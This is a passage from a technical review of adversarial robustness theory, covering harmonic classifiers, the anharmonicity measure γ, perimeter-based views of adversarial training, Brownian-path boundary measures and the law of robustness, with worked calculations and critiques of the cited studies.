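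To make the energy easy to compute, they introduced "harmonic features", functions φ₁, φ₂, … for which the integral of ∇φⱼ·∇φₖ is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. The energy of Σaₖφₖ is then the sum of the squared coefficients. Despite the name, these features need not have a zero Laplacian. For example, √(3/8)x² on the interval from −1 to 1 qualifies as a feature because its Dirichlet energy is 1, but its second derivative is not zero.

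The scaling of the features suggests why the method worked on the disc. On the edge, the ordinary feature of degree k has size √((k + 1)/π), while the rescaled one has size 1/√(πk). At degree 30, these sizes are 3.1 and 0.10. Fitting a label with fine oscillations therefore needs much larger coefficients after rescaling, which the penalty discourages.

Holomorphic functions cannot form spikes at points inside the disc, because the mean-value property makes each value the average of the values around it. This property doesn't apply at the edge, so spikes can form there. With polynomials up to degree K, the least energy needed to produce a value of 1 at one edge point is π/(1 + ½ + … + 1/K). This is 0.79 for K = 30 and 0.22 for K = 1,000,000, and goes to zero as K grows. Barati and colleagues suggest encoding a pixel intensity x between 0 and 1 as e^(iπx), which would put every image on the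 edge.

Their proof that the energy rule is robust has a gap, because minimising an average over a region does not minimise the slope along every path. They argue that a function with minimal energy also minimises the length of the image of every path through the input space, and so crosses the decision boundary as rarely as possible. In the example of the ball and the sphere, however, the harmonic solution has the lowest energy and is still the steepest near the inner class. Crossing the boundary rarely does not guarantee a large adversarial distance either, since that solution crosses it only once on the way out.

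Barati and colleagues also trained two polynomial classifiers on part of a standard set of handwritten digits, one with ordinary orthonormal features and one with harmonic features. They attacked both with perturbations made by taking one gradient step of fixed ℓ2 length on a separate small ReLU network. They report in a graph that the harmonic features reduced the damage. This is weak evidence of a larger adversarial distance, because perturbations designed for a different model need not point towards the polynomial's nearest boundary. An attack using the polynomial's own gradients would be a better test. Even if the harmonic features also reduced the damage from that attack, the result would support the energy penalty as a form of gradient regularisation but would not show that harmonicity had any effect of its own.

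For neural networks, they consider an idealised model with infinitely many hidden units, f(x) = ∫h(ω)s(x; ω)dω, where ω stands for the parameters of a hidden unit, s for its activation and h(ω) for its output weight. Minimising the Dirichlet energy of h leads to the Poisson equation

−Δh(ω) = Σ λₙtₙs(xₙ; ω),

where tₙ is the label of training example xₙ and λₙ is its multiplier. The Laplacian here is taken over the parameters ω, not the input x. The equation limits how output weights vary between similar units, which does not make the network harmonic as a function of its input. For example, if h is 1 for every ω between 0 and 1, its Laplacian is zero. With s(x; ω) = max(0, x − ω), the network computes x²/2 on that interval, and its second derivative is 1.

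In a one-dimensional test with ReLU units, the harmonic version was more stable than the ordinary one, but Barati and colleagues acknowledge that it did not maximise the margin. They suspect they chose an unsuitable domain for the parameters, and they leave solving the Poisson equation for practical networks to future work.

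## Measuring harmonicity and the shape of the decision boundary

A useful classifier is never exactly harmonic, so applying the idea means measuring how far a network departs from harmonicity and checking whether that departure predicts vulnerability. Kersting and colleagues at the payments company Visa tried their measure on four small models, two of each of two kinds, and on two image classifiers. They wanted a check that needs neither correct labels nor access to a model's internals. A fraud detector, for example, may run for months before anyone learns which transactions were fraudulent.

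### Computing γ

Their measure, the anharmonicity γ, is the amount by which a function fails the mean-value property at a point:

γ(x, r) = |f(x) − average of f over the ball of radius r around x|.

When the radius is small and f is smooth, the Taylor expansion behind that property gives γ ≈ r²|Δf|/(2(n + 2)). For a CIFAR-10 image and r = 0.5, this multiplies |Δf| by only 0.00004. In high dimensions, γ is therefore tiny unless the second derivatives are large and mostly share a sign.

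A computer has to replace the ball with a finite set of points. Random points are a poor choice because the average of N random points at distance r from x typically lies about r/√N away from x, so the slope of f adds error to the measure of curvature. Kersting and colleagues use the corners of a regular simplex centred on x, which is an equilateral triangle in the plane and a tetrahedron in three dimensions. They often add the mirror image of each corner. The steps from x to the corners sum to zero, so the slope cancels exactly.

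All the corners lie on the surface of the ball, which changes the small-radius form to r²|Δf|/(2n). The difference hardly matters when n is large. As a check, they applied the method to the sum of the squared coordinates and to the same sum with alternating signs, which is harmonic. It gave 1 for the first and 0 for the second in every dimension they tried. However, the corners reproduce the true average only for the lowest-order terms of the Taylor series, and the method gave a small nonzero γ for a harmonic product of sines and exponentials.

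### The Wine models

The first test used the Wine dataset, which records chemical measurements of three wines. Kersting and colleagues kept only two of the thirteen measurements so they could draw the decision boundaries. They trained two boosted decision tree models (sums of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and two neural networks. Each pair had one sensible model and one that they expected to overfit. They averaged γ with r = 0.05 over a grid covering a 5 × 3 rectangle that contained all the data.

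| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Average γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees: 5, depth 1 | 85% | 83% | 0.014 |
| Trees: 200, depth up to 100 | 100% | 80% | 0.051 |
| Network: one hidden layer | 82% | 83% | 0.016 |
| Network: three hidden layers | 86% | 79% | 0.027 |

In both pairs the overfitted model has the higher γ, and this held at every radius they tried. They computed γ without any test labels. The differences in test accuracy are small, though. The dataset contains 178 wines and they set aside a fifth for testing, so three or four percentage points amount to one or two wines. They also suggest that someone might prefer the small trees to the small network because the trees have a lower γ (0.014 versus 0.016), but the stated sampling errors of 0.002 and 0.001 are too large to rank the two.

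The test included no attacks on these models, so it concerns overfitting, not adversarial distance. Here f was the predicted class, which is constant on each side of the decision boundary, so γ is zero at every point farther than r from the boundary.

### Why γ measures the length of the boundary

Take two classes with labels 0 and 1. At a point labelled 0, the average of f over the ball is the fraction of the ball labelled 1, so γ is that fraction. At a point labelled 1, γ is the fraction labelled 0. The average of γ over a region is therefore the probability that a random point in the region and a random neighbour within distance r have different labels.

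To calculate it, fix the step δ from the point to its neighbour. If the boundary is straight and ν is the unit vector perpendicular to it, the step changes the label only for points in a strip beside the boundary of width |δ·ν|. The strip's share of the region is its width times the boundary's length, divided by the region's area. It remains to average the width over all directions of δ. For steps of length r in the plane, the average of r|cos θ| is 2r/π. In a region of height H with a straight boundary running across it, this gives

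average γ = 2r/(πH),

which is the formula that Kersting and colleagues obtain by integrating over circles. Averaging over the whole disc, as the definition of γ requires, gives 4r/(3πH). A boundary that winds about has more length in the same region, and γ rises in proportion as long as the boundary is nearly straight at the scale of r.

Applying the formula for circles to the Wine rectangle converts the two values for the trees into boundary lengths of about 7 and 24. This fits the drawings, in which the overfitted boundary is far more convoluted. The three wines were labelled with numbers, so a boundary between the lowest and highest labels produces twice the jump, and therefore twice the γ, of a boundary between neighbouring labels. This numbering is arbitrary, and changing it would change γ without changing any decisions.

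The length of a decision boundary does not determine where it lies. Suppose the two classes lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). In a rectangle around them, the vertical lines x = 0 and x = 0.99 have the same length, so classifiers with these boundaries have the same average γ. The adversarial distance is 1 at both points for the first classifier, but only 0.01 at (1, 0) for the second.

Kersting and colleagues offer another reason why harmonic models should resist attack, which is that harmonic functions describe minimal surfaces, the shapes that soap films take. This holds only approximately. The graph of f is a minimal surface if

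(1 + ‖∇f‖²)Δf = ∇fᵀH∇f,

where H is now the Hessian. When the slope is much smaller than 1, both the right-hand side and ‖∇f‖² are negligible and the condition reduces to Δf = 0. But the harmonic function x² − y² already fails at the point (1, 0), where the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 8. Network scores are often far steeper than that. The surface in question is also the graph of the score, not the decision boundary, and even a boundary that is itself minimal can lie close to the data. A flat plane is a minimal surface wherever one puts it.

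### The image test

The second test used two networks trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT). Kersting and colleagues gave both networks 100 photographs from each of ten animal classes, reduced to 100 × 100 greyscale pixels, so n = 10,000. The networks had been trained on colour photographs, and the change made them much less accurate on some classes, with ResNet-50 recognising only 34% of the chickens.

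In so many dimensions, moving to a corner of the simplex is almost the same as changing one pixel. They changed pixels by 100 intensity levels out of 255, up or down, which gives 20,000 neighbouring images. To save time, they drew a random 0.1% of these, about 20, and compared the logit of the predicted class at the original image with its average over the sample.

To find out which images were vulnerable, they searched for a sequence of changes that raised γ. At each step they sampled neighbouring images, computed γ at each and moved to the one with the highest value. They called an image stable if its predicted class was unchanged after 25 steps, which alter up to 25 pixels. The share of stable images ranged from 52% for ResNet-50 on butterflies to 92% for ResNet-50 on cows.

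This search can produce adversarial examples, but it is an awkward test of γ's predictive value. The attack works by increasing γ, so its success does not show that an attacker who ignores γ would find the same images easy. The test also lacks a comparison with 25 random pixel changes of the same size. Each change is large, about 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and networks given unfamiliar greyscale images might change their predictions even if the pixels were chosen without using γ. A standard gradient attack would have given a measure closer to the adversarial distance.

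They compare stability with Pe^(−25γ) rather than γ alone, where P is the probability of the predicted class. They reason that each step lowers the class's logit by about γ, so 25 steps lower it by about 25γ. On average, the logit fell by 0.88, close to the predicted 0.94. For cats, it fell much less than predicted, by 0.67 instead of 1.34 for ResNet-50 and by 0.81 instead of 2.05 for ViT.

The next step of the derivation is weaker. Lowering a logit by 0.94 multiplies the odds of the class by 0.39, but it multiplies the probability by about 0.39 only if the probability is small. The probabilities in their table run from 0.76 to 0.999, and a probability of 0.99 would fall to 0.975, not to 0.39. Their formula for P also gives every other class the average logit, so it leaves out the runner-up, whose score determines the margin.

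Their table has twenty rows of averages, one for each of ten classes in two networks. They describe the correlation between the predictor and stability as reasonable but give no figure. The correlations below were calculated for this report from those twenty rows.

| Correlated with stability | All rows | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Class probability P | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
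| Pe^(−25γ) | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The correlation between γ and stability has the expected sign but is weak. For ResNet-50 it is almost absent. P alone predicts that model's stability well, and multiplying P by the factor that contains γ spoils the prediction. For ViT the factor helps somewhat. ViT's cats have by far the highest γ, 0.082, but their stability of 76% is about the overall average. Without that row, the correlation between γ and stability strengthens to −0.33. Class averages can also hide a relation that holds from image to image. In a plot of all 2,000 images, Kersting and colleagues found that the unstable ones tended to combine a high γ with a low probability. This suggests that γ and P together have some practical use, but it doesn't separate the contribution of γ from that of P.

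It is also doubtful that the numbers in this test measure harmonicity. The slope cancels when averaged over all the corners of a simplex, but not over 20 corners drawn at random. A linear logit with a gradient of length s per intensity level has a true γ of zero, yet its average over 20 random single-pixel changes of 100 levels differs from its value at the image by about s/√20, or 0.22s. A gradient length of about 0.2 would therefore be enough to produce the table's average γ of 0.037 without any curvature. Kersting and colleagues present γ as different from sensitivity to the input, and in the Wine tests it was, but in the image test a high γ may only mean that the logit is steep. Choosing the 20 changes in opposite pairs would have removed this error without extra computation.

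Finally, these values of γ grow with the scale of the logits, so a comparison between ResNet-50 and ViT needs their margins too.

### What random neighbours miss

Even with better sampling, an average over a ball can miss adversarial vulnerability, because it gives each point equal weight and an attacker needs only one. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any given plane through its centre, which is another form of the √n gap between random and adversarial perturbations.

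Suppose n = 10,000, as in the image test, and a flat decision boundary passes at a distance of r/10 from x, so an attacker can change the decision by moving x a tenth of the radius. Less than 10⁻²⁰ of the ball's volume lies beyond the boundary. If f is the predicted label, γ is equally small. A billion random points from the ball would almost certainly all receive the same label, and the estimated γ would then be zero, its best possible value. If f is a linear score, γ is exactly zero.

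Changing single pixels works no better. If the direction towards the boundary involves all 10,000 pixels equally, changing one pixel by r moves the image only r/100 towards the boundary. None of the 20,000 images made by adding or subtracting r at one pixel crosses it, although ten such changes with the right signs would reach it.

Sutton and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that high-dimensional classifiers in general can be accurate and stable under random perturbations yet easy to attack, so adding random noise is an inefficient way to detect the vulnerability. A high γ can still be a useful warning, but a low γ, which is the reading people would rely on in a safety check, is not evidence that the boundary is far away.

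Kersting, Vedala and colleagues (2024) adapt γ to language models in *Harmonic LLMs are Trustworthy*. They add random control characters to a question, convert the answers into vectors, and measure the angle between the original answer and the average of the others. Human raters tended to find answers with a low γ more trustworthy. This is evidence about consistency under random changes, not under changes chosen by an attacker.

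### Adversarial training as a penalty on the perimeter

The link between γ and boundary length is worth pursuing because a kind of boundary length determines robustness. In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) consider a two-class problem where the classifier may be any set A of inputs. Inputs in A are labeled 1 and all others 0. The attacker may move each input by any distance less than ε.

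An attacked input ends up misclassified in one of two cases. Either the classifier was wrong already, or it was right but the other label's region begins less than ε away. The two cases don't overlap, so

error under attack = ordinary error + share of data that is correct but within ε of the other region.

Bungert and colleagues write the last term as ε times a "nonlocal perimeter" of A. The name makes sense if the data have a smooth density, because the correctly classified inputs near the boundary then fill two thin strips of width ε, with class 0 just outside A and class 1 just inside. The share of data in each strip is roughly its width times its length times the density there. Dividing by ε leaves the length of the boundary, weighted by how much data lies beside it. In more than two dimensions, surface area replaces length.

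The weighting distinguishes the two vertical lines in the earlier example, x = 0 and x = 0.99. They have equal lengths, but for ε = 0.05 only the second has any data within ε of it. Minimising the error under attack moves the boundary into the gap between the classes, which minimising its plain length need not do.

The identity only rearranges terms, but it connects adversarial training with well-studied problems in image processing, where penalizing the perimeter removes ragged edges from a noisy picture. Bungert and colleagues use this connection to prove that, for Euclidean distance and any ε, at least one optimal classifier has a smooth boundary. Locally, this boundary is the graph of a function whose slope changes by at most a constant times s^(1/3) between points a distance s apart. This holds even when the data are a finite set of points, and even when the classifier with the lowest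 ordinary error has a ragged boundary. So an attacker who can move every input by a fixed amount creates an incentive to smooth the boundary.

*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) covers adversarial training as ε goes to zero. Several classifiers may share the lowest possible ordinary error, for example because no data lie between the classes. Under certain conditions, adversarial training in this limit selects the one with the smallest weighted perimeter.

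These theorems are about the best classifier among all possible sets, found by exact minimisation. A trained network can represent only some of those sets, and training only approximates the best attack. The theorems therefore describe the goal of adversarial training, and only experiments can show how close training gets to it.

Bungert and colleagues also analyse a weaker attacker, who receives one random point near the input and can use it or keep the original input. The error this attacker adds is the probability that a random neighbour turns a correct decision into a wrong one. When both classes are equally common and have the same distribution, this probability equals, up to a constant factor, the average difference between the classifier's outputs at an input and at a random neighbour. For hard labels and neighbours drawn uniformly from a ball, that average difference is the average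 of γ over the data. So γ with hard labels roughly measures the harm done by an attacker who gets one random try, whereas adversarial training guards against an attacker who can search the whole ball.

Near a flat boundary, an attacker who searches a ball of radius ε threatens two strips with a total width of 2ε. An attacker who tries one random perturbation does as much harm, on average, as if the total width were the mean of |δ·ν|, which is about 0.8ε/√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is 0.014ε, about 140 times smaller than 2ε. If every boundary were nearly flat at the scale of ε, this ratio would be the same for all classifiers. The two measures would then rank classifiers in the same order, and a practitioner could use γ at the data points as a substitute that takes less computation.

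They differ when the wrong region is thin. The table compares two classifiers on data spread evenly over a square of side 1, with r = ε = 0.05. The first divides the square in half with a straight boundary. The second gives the whole square one label, except for a strip 0.001 wide across the middle.

| Wrong region | Average γ | Share of points within 0.05 of the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the square | 0.021 | 10% |
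| Strip of width 0.001 | 0.002 | 10% |

An attacker can change the label of about one point in ten in either case, but γ is ten times smaller for the strip, even though the strip has two edges and therefore twice the boundary length. γ is no longer proportional to length once the ball is much wider than the strip, because a random neighbour usually lands outside the strip. γ is then about twice the strip's area. The pockets that Szegedy and colleagues suspected would be small regions of this kind, so a measure that is insensitive to such regions cannot show whether the pockets exist.

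### Brownian paths and fine structure

*Heating Up Decision Boundaries* (Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee, 2021) introduces a measure based on the fact that a continuous random path cannot jump over a strip without crossing it. If the decision boundary is held at a constant temperature, the amount of heat that reaches an image x within a time t equals the probability that a particle in Brownian motion, starting from x, hits the boundary before time t. One can estimate this probability by simulating many random paths, without solving the heat equation.

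For each image they consider a ball of radius r and set t = r²/n, which makes a typical path end about r away from x. They then use two quantities. The first, μ, is the fraction of the ball's volume that the network misclassifies. The second, ψ, is the probability that a path enters the misclassified region at any time up to t. They combine them as

τ = ψ^(n/(n−2)) / μ.

For a CIFAR-10 image the exponent is 1.0007, so τ is approximately ψ/μ, the probability that a random path ever reaches an error divided by the probability that a random point in the ball is an error.

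If the boundary is flat, τ is about 2 in high dimensions, except when the boundary is far from x. This follows from the reflection principle. A path that has reached a plane is equally likely to end on either side of it, so the probability of touching the plane is twice the probability of ending beyond it. For a thin spike, τ grows without limit as the radius shrinks, because the spike's volume falls faster than the probability that a path touches it. A region that surrounds the image lowers τ, because a path reaches it mainly near the end of its run and has little time to leave again.

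As a baseline they use a measure from Ford and colleagues, who in 2019 studied the relation between errors in random noise and adversarial distance. It rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Add Gaussian noise of typical length r to an image and take the median distance from the noisy copies to the boundary. This median can be at most

−rΦ⁻¹(μ)/√n,

and it reaches that limit only if the misclassified region is a half-space. For μ = 1% on a CIFAR-10 image, the limit is 0.042r. The ratio of the measured median to the limit, called the isoperimetric saturation, therefore approaches 1 as the boundary becomes flatter. The inequality also says something about robustness to noise: once a network errs on 1% of the ball, no shape of the boundary can keep errors farther from typical noisy images than a flat one does.

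Georgiev and colleagues measured both quantities at 1,000 test images for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on MNIST. They adjusted each ball until 1% of its volume was misclassified, then simulated 10,000 paths of 400 steps. They compared ordinary training with training on Gaussian noise and with adversarial training.

Both defences flattened the boundary by the isoperimetric measure. The balls that contained 1% errors also became larger, especially after training on noise, so errors had moved away from the images. One plain convolutional network on MNIST did not show the flattening as clearly. Part of the effect could come from the measurement, which used a gradient attack to estimate the distance to the boundary. If the attack misses the nearest point, it overestimates the distance and the boundary looks flatter than it is. One would expect such failures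 most in defended networks, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar reduction in curvature by a different method.

Neither defence made the boundaries flat by the heat measure, since τ still did not cluster around its value for a plane. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that defended boundaries keep "wiggles and pockets" too small for distance-based measures to detect.

This conclusion rests on two departures from the flat case that have different meanings. At most images τ was below the flat value, which spikes can't explain because they raise τ. Georgiev and colleagues give a simpler model that fits the CIFAR-10 values, in which the boundary bends gently round the image like part of a sphere with a radius of about 12.3r. Even this slight bend lowers τ, because a path drifts about r sideways and the sphere comes closer to it over that distance. In 3,072 dimensions, a calculation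 with μ = 1% puts τ near 1.4 for this shape, compared with 2 for a plane. Bends of this size hardly change the isoperimetric measure, which stayed at 96% or more as Georgiev and colleagues bent a plane into part of a sphere with a radius of 15r. Most of the evidence from τ therefore points to a boundary that curves smoothly round the data, and such a curve is little sign of a weakness.

The evidence for spikes comes from the few images where τ was very large. It exceeded 10 at up to 1.3% of images after ordinary training, 2.1% after adversarial training and 2.6% after training on noise. A random path from one of these images was at least five times as likely to touch an error as it would be if the boundary were flat and the volume of errors were the same. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a defence adds many constraints on the boundary, and that these sometimes conflict and leave it more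 jagged in places.

With 1,000 images, these percentages correspond to about 13, 21 and 26 cases. The difference between 13 and 21 could easily be chance, and the difference between 13 and 26 is only just large enough to take seriously. It is safer to say that defences do not seem to remove the spikes than that they add to them. Large values are rare in all three groups, which also counts against the idea that narrow pockets surround nearly every image, at least for pockets wide enough to show up on a 400-step path.

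Because every ball has a 1% error rate, a defended network is also examined at a larger radius than an undefended one. If τ is unchanged, the boundary has a similar shape in proportion to its distance, but the defended network may still be harder to fool with a perturbation of fixed length.

Georgiev and colleagues prove that, for a given distance to the boundary, a large τ forces the boundary to curve sharply somewhere. But this result is weak in high dimensions, because their lower bound on the curvature is proportional to τ^(1/n). For a CIFAR-10 image, raising τ from 2 to 10 raises the bound by about 0.05%.

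Georgiev and colleagues also tried to change τ directly, by training the MNIST network on images taken from the points where Brownian paths first crossed its boundary. This raised τ considerably without changing the isoperimetric saturation, so the two measures can vary independently. The network had the lowest clean accuracy of the group, 97.2% compared with 99.0% for ordinary training, and it also performed worst under attack and noise. This is consistent with spikes making a network fragile, but the training may have harmed the network in other ways. They did not find a training method that brought τ to its value for a flat boundary while keeping the network competitive.

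## Limits set by the data, the dimension and the size of the network

A network may be fragile because every accurate classifier of the same data would be fragile too, or because no network of its size could be both accurate and smooth. Either would limit how much robustness a network could gain from changing the shape of its function. In theorems about these limits, d is usually the number of input coordinates and n the number of training examples. For the CIFAR-10 training set, d = 3,072 and n = 50,000.

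### Concentration of measure

Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, illustrate the first possibility with points spread evenly over the unit sphere. Points with a positive first coordinate x₁ belong to class A and the rest to class B, so a classifier with its boundary at x₁ = 0 makes no errors. The average of x₁² is 1/d. By Markov's inequality, x₁² is therefore at least 1/√d with probability at most 1/√d, which means that |x₁| reaches d^(−1/4) with at most that probability. For d = 3,072, at least 98% of the points lie within about 0.13 of the boundary, and a normal approximation puts half of them within 0.012. Two random points are about 1.41 apart, so a step that is tiny by comparison changes the classifier's decision at almost any input.

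That step also changes the correct label, so it is not an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense. A second version of the argument concerns errors, and it uses a property that Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, define as follows. A distribution satisfies c-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

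When d is large, a function that is not steep is therefore almost constant on nearly all of the data. Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d in each coordinate have a typical length of 1 and satisfy the inequality with c = 1.

Suppose a classifier errs on a set E of probability μ, and let D(x) be the distance from x to E. Like any distance to a set, D has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Let m be its average. On E itself D is zero, so there it differs from its average by m, and the inequality gives μ ≤ 2 exp(−dm²/(2c)). Hence

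m ≤ √(2c log(2/μ)/d).

For Gaussian inputs with d = 3,072 and an error rate of 1%, the average distance to an error is at most 0.059. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises this limit only to 0.097. The proof uses nothing about the classifier except its error rate.

Bubeck and Sellke cite *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Gilmer and colleagues, as an earlier proposal that concentration and adversarial examples are related. Gilmer and colleagues studied two classes on concentric spheres with a clear gap between the spheres, so a perfect classifier can be robust. But if a classifier errs on a small fixed fraction of one sphere, a typical point on that sphere has an error within a distance of order 1/√d, where d is the dimension. A gap between classes therefore protects a classifier only if it makes almost no errors within each class.

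### Smooth sources of images

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) instead assume that a generator g maps a vector z of independent standard normal latent variables to an image g(z). The classifier can be any function, and their result depends on the smoothness of the generator.

Suppose the map g from latent vectors to images has Lipschitz constant L, and the classifier gives two labels equally often. The labels then divide the latent space into two regions of probability ½. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the fraction of latent vectors within a distance t of the region with the other label is smallest when the boundary is flat. In that case it is 2Φ(t) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A latent step of length t moves the image by at most Lt. Setting t = 2 shows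 that, for at least 95% of images, some perturbation of length at most 2L changes the decision.

More classes make this worse. If all classes are equally common, a perturbation of length L is enough for at least 68% of images when there are two classes, 89% when there are ten and 98% when there are a thousand.

The limit depends on the number of latent variables and on L. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, which is about 10 for 100 latent variables. With ten classes and L = 1, the average distance to the boundary is then at most 4.7% of an image's length. DeepFool found perturbations averaging 2.3% for a CIFAR-10 network, so if L were 1, the data alone would account for much of the network's fragility. If L were 5, the limit would be 24%, and the data would account for little of the fragility.

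The bound is exact when distances in image space match those in latent space and the decision boundary is flat in latent space. Such a boundary can be strongly curved in image space, so the most robust classifier for these data may not look smooth there.

The theorem concerns perturbed images that the generator could itself have produced. Much smaller perturbations may fool an ordinary network if they result in images the generator could not have produced. Fawzi and colleagues show that modifying the classifier removes most of this extra weakness. The modified classifier finds the generated image nearest to its input and returns the original classifier's label for that image. Suppose x is a generated image, no generated image within r of x has a different label, and an attacker moves x by less than r/2. Because x is itself a generated image, the one nearest to the attacked input is less than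 r/2 from that input. It is therefore less than r from x, so the label stays the same.

The theorem applies to every classifier, including people. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if human vision withstands perturbations of this size, no smooth generator with many latent variables can describe natural images. For any task that people perform robustly, the theorem restricts what the data can be like but cannot explain why networks do worse than people.

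### Whether photographs meet the assumptions

Bastounis and colleagues also describe a result that applies to any classifier, provided the data are not concentrated in too small a part of the input space. Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). For example, suppose a classifier labels at most half of the unit sphere in d dimensions "cat". The "cat" points that are farther than ε from every point outside that region make up at most about ½exp(−dε²/2) of the sphere. If real cat pictures are nowhere more than U times as dense as evenly spread points, at most about U times that fraction of them are safe from perturbations of size ε.

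With d = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and U = 1,000, this leaves about 0.01% of cat pictures safe. But photographs probably fill a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. If the fraction were 2^(−d), U would be at least 2^d, and the theorem would give no useful bound until ε reached about 1.18, which is more than the radius of the sphere. Adding pixels wouldn't help, because U would grow with d.

The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between differently labelled training images don't settle whether the real classes are separated, because points in a finite sample are far apart in high dimensions even when their classes touch. Among 50,000 random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere, labelled by hemisphere, the closest pair with different labels is about 1.34 apart, although half of the points lie within 0.012 of the true boundary.

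Certificates are better evidence because they cover every point in a ball around an input. Suppose the 3,072 values of an image were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a classifier used ten labels equally often. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at most 32% of inputs could have an adversarial distance above 36/255, and at most 1.5% could have one above 108/255. The best LipNeXt network certified 81.7% and 55.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images at these distances. Photographs are therefore much less concentrated than random noise with that standard deviation, and concentration does not make vulnerability at these distances inevitable on CIFAR-10.

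The same certificates are compatible with a smooth generator. With the figure for 108/255, Fawzi and colleagues' theorem implies only that an exact generator for CIFAR-10 would need a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1.4.

### The law of robustness

Even when a robust classifier exists, a network may have too few parameters to represent it. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) conjectured that a two-layer network with k neurons that fits n generic examples perfectly must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least √(n/k). Keeping the constant moderate would then take about one neuron per example, whereas fitting the examples takes about one neuron per d examples, where d is the input dimension.

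Bubeck and Sellke proved a law of this kind for nearly any model with p adjustable parameters. The labels y lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise, meaning that the input does not fully determine them. The noise level σ² is the average variance of y given x. If the labels are ±1 and 5% of them are flipped at random, for example, σ² is 0.19, and no predictor can have a smaller average squared error on new data. A network with a training error of 0.04 must have memorised some of the flips. The theorem states that, with high probability, every function in the class whose training error is at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant of order at least

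(ε/σ)√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors.

A smooth function can still fit the data. If the training inputs are at least 1 apart, one such function is a sum of smooth bumps of radius 1, each centred at an input and multiplied by its label. For random points on the sphere, this function has a moderate Lipschitz constant, but it has to store every training example, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. The law shows that no other construction can fit the data this smoothly with far fewer.

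The proof counts functions, starting with the probability that a single one fits the data. This function f has Lipschitz constant L and is fixed before the data are drawn, and the labels are coin flips. If f equals 1 on some inputs and −1 on others, isoperimetry implies that at least one of these two sets has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half of the n examples have the label f assigns on that set, and f fits them all only if they all land in it. Ignoring constants in the exponent, this happens with probability at most exp(−nd/L²).

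With N candidate functions, the probability that any of them fits the data is at most N exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but rounding each parameter to a fine grid hardly changes the function and leaves only finitely many candidates, with log N about p times a logarithmic factor. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least of order nd/L². Rearranging gives the law, in which L must be at least of order √(nd/p).

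For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. The table gives √(nd/p) for two network sizes. The last column uses d = 40, roughly the effective dimension of ImageNet estimated in a study that Bubeck and Sellke cite.

| Parameters p | d = 3,072 | d = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 million | 1.24 | 0.14 |

These values assume inputs with a typical length of about 1. With a margin of 1, a Lipschitz constant of 12.4 would guarantee a radius of 0.08, and a constant of 1.24 would guarantee a radius of 0.8.

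Only the ratios between the values mean much. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, derives explicit constants without trying to optimise them. His bound multiplies √(nd/p) by ε/512, and the logarithm reduces it further. It holds only if nε² is at least 4,096 log(16/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, ε must be at least 0.69, so at least a fifth of the labels would have to be randomly flipped. Even then, the bound for a million parameters would be below 0.02.

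### Premises of the law

Some limit on the size of the parameters is necessary, because one enormous number can serve as an index into a list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke used this principle to build a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that can match three quarters of the random labels on up to 2^d/100 points, while its Lipschitz constant stays of order d^(3/2). *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) shows that two-layer networks with piecewise linear units need no such limit. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most 2L at a kink, however large the weights that produce the kink. Shmalo therefore counts the functions that satisfy this bound instead of the weights, which proves the original conjecture for two-layer ReLU networks up to a logarithmic factor.

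Assuming label noise is less natural for photographs, because most have a clear label. Without noise, the class might contain a smooth and perfectly accurate function, and then no lower bound could hold. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard part of the problem, such as the last few per cent of errors on MNIST, as if it were noise. They also point out that the law does not apply if training stops when the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which early stopping improved robustness.

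The dimension d enters the formula through the assumption of isoperimetry. The proof also covers mixtures of a moderate number of isoperimetric distributions, so the classes can be far apart. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, obtained two weaker bounds assuming only that the inputs are bounded. One is of order √(n/p), without the factor √d. The other is of order n^(1/d) and holds for any number of parameters, but n^(1/d) is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10. This second bound becomes restrictive only when n grows faster than exponentially in d.

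Peter replaces isoperimetry with a weaker form of concentration and keeps the rate √(nd/p), but his result holds only if the model is small enough relative to the data. For 50,000 examples the limit is about 790,000 parameters, so this extension doesn't cover the large networks that the law was meant to explain.

### Tests and objections

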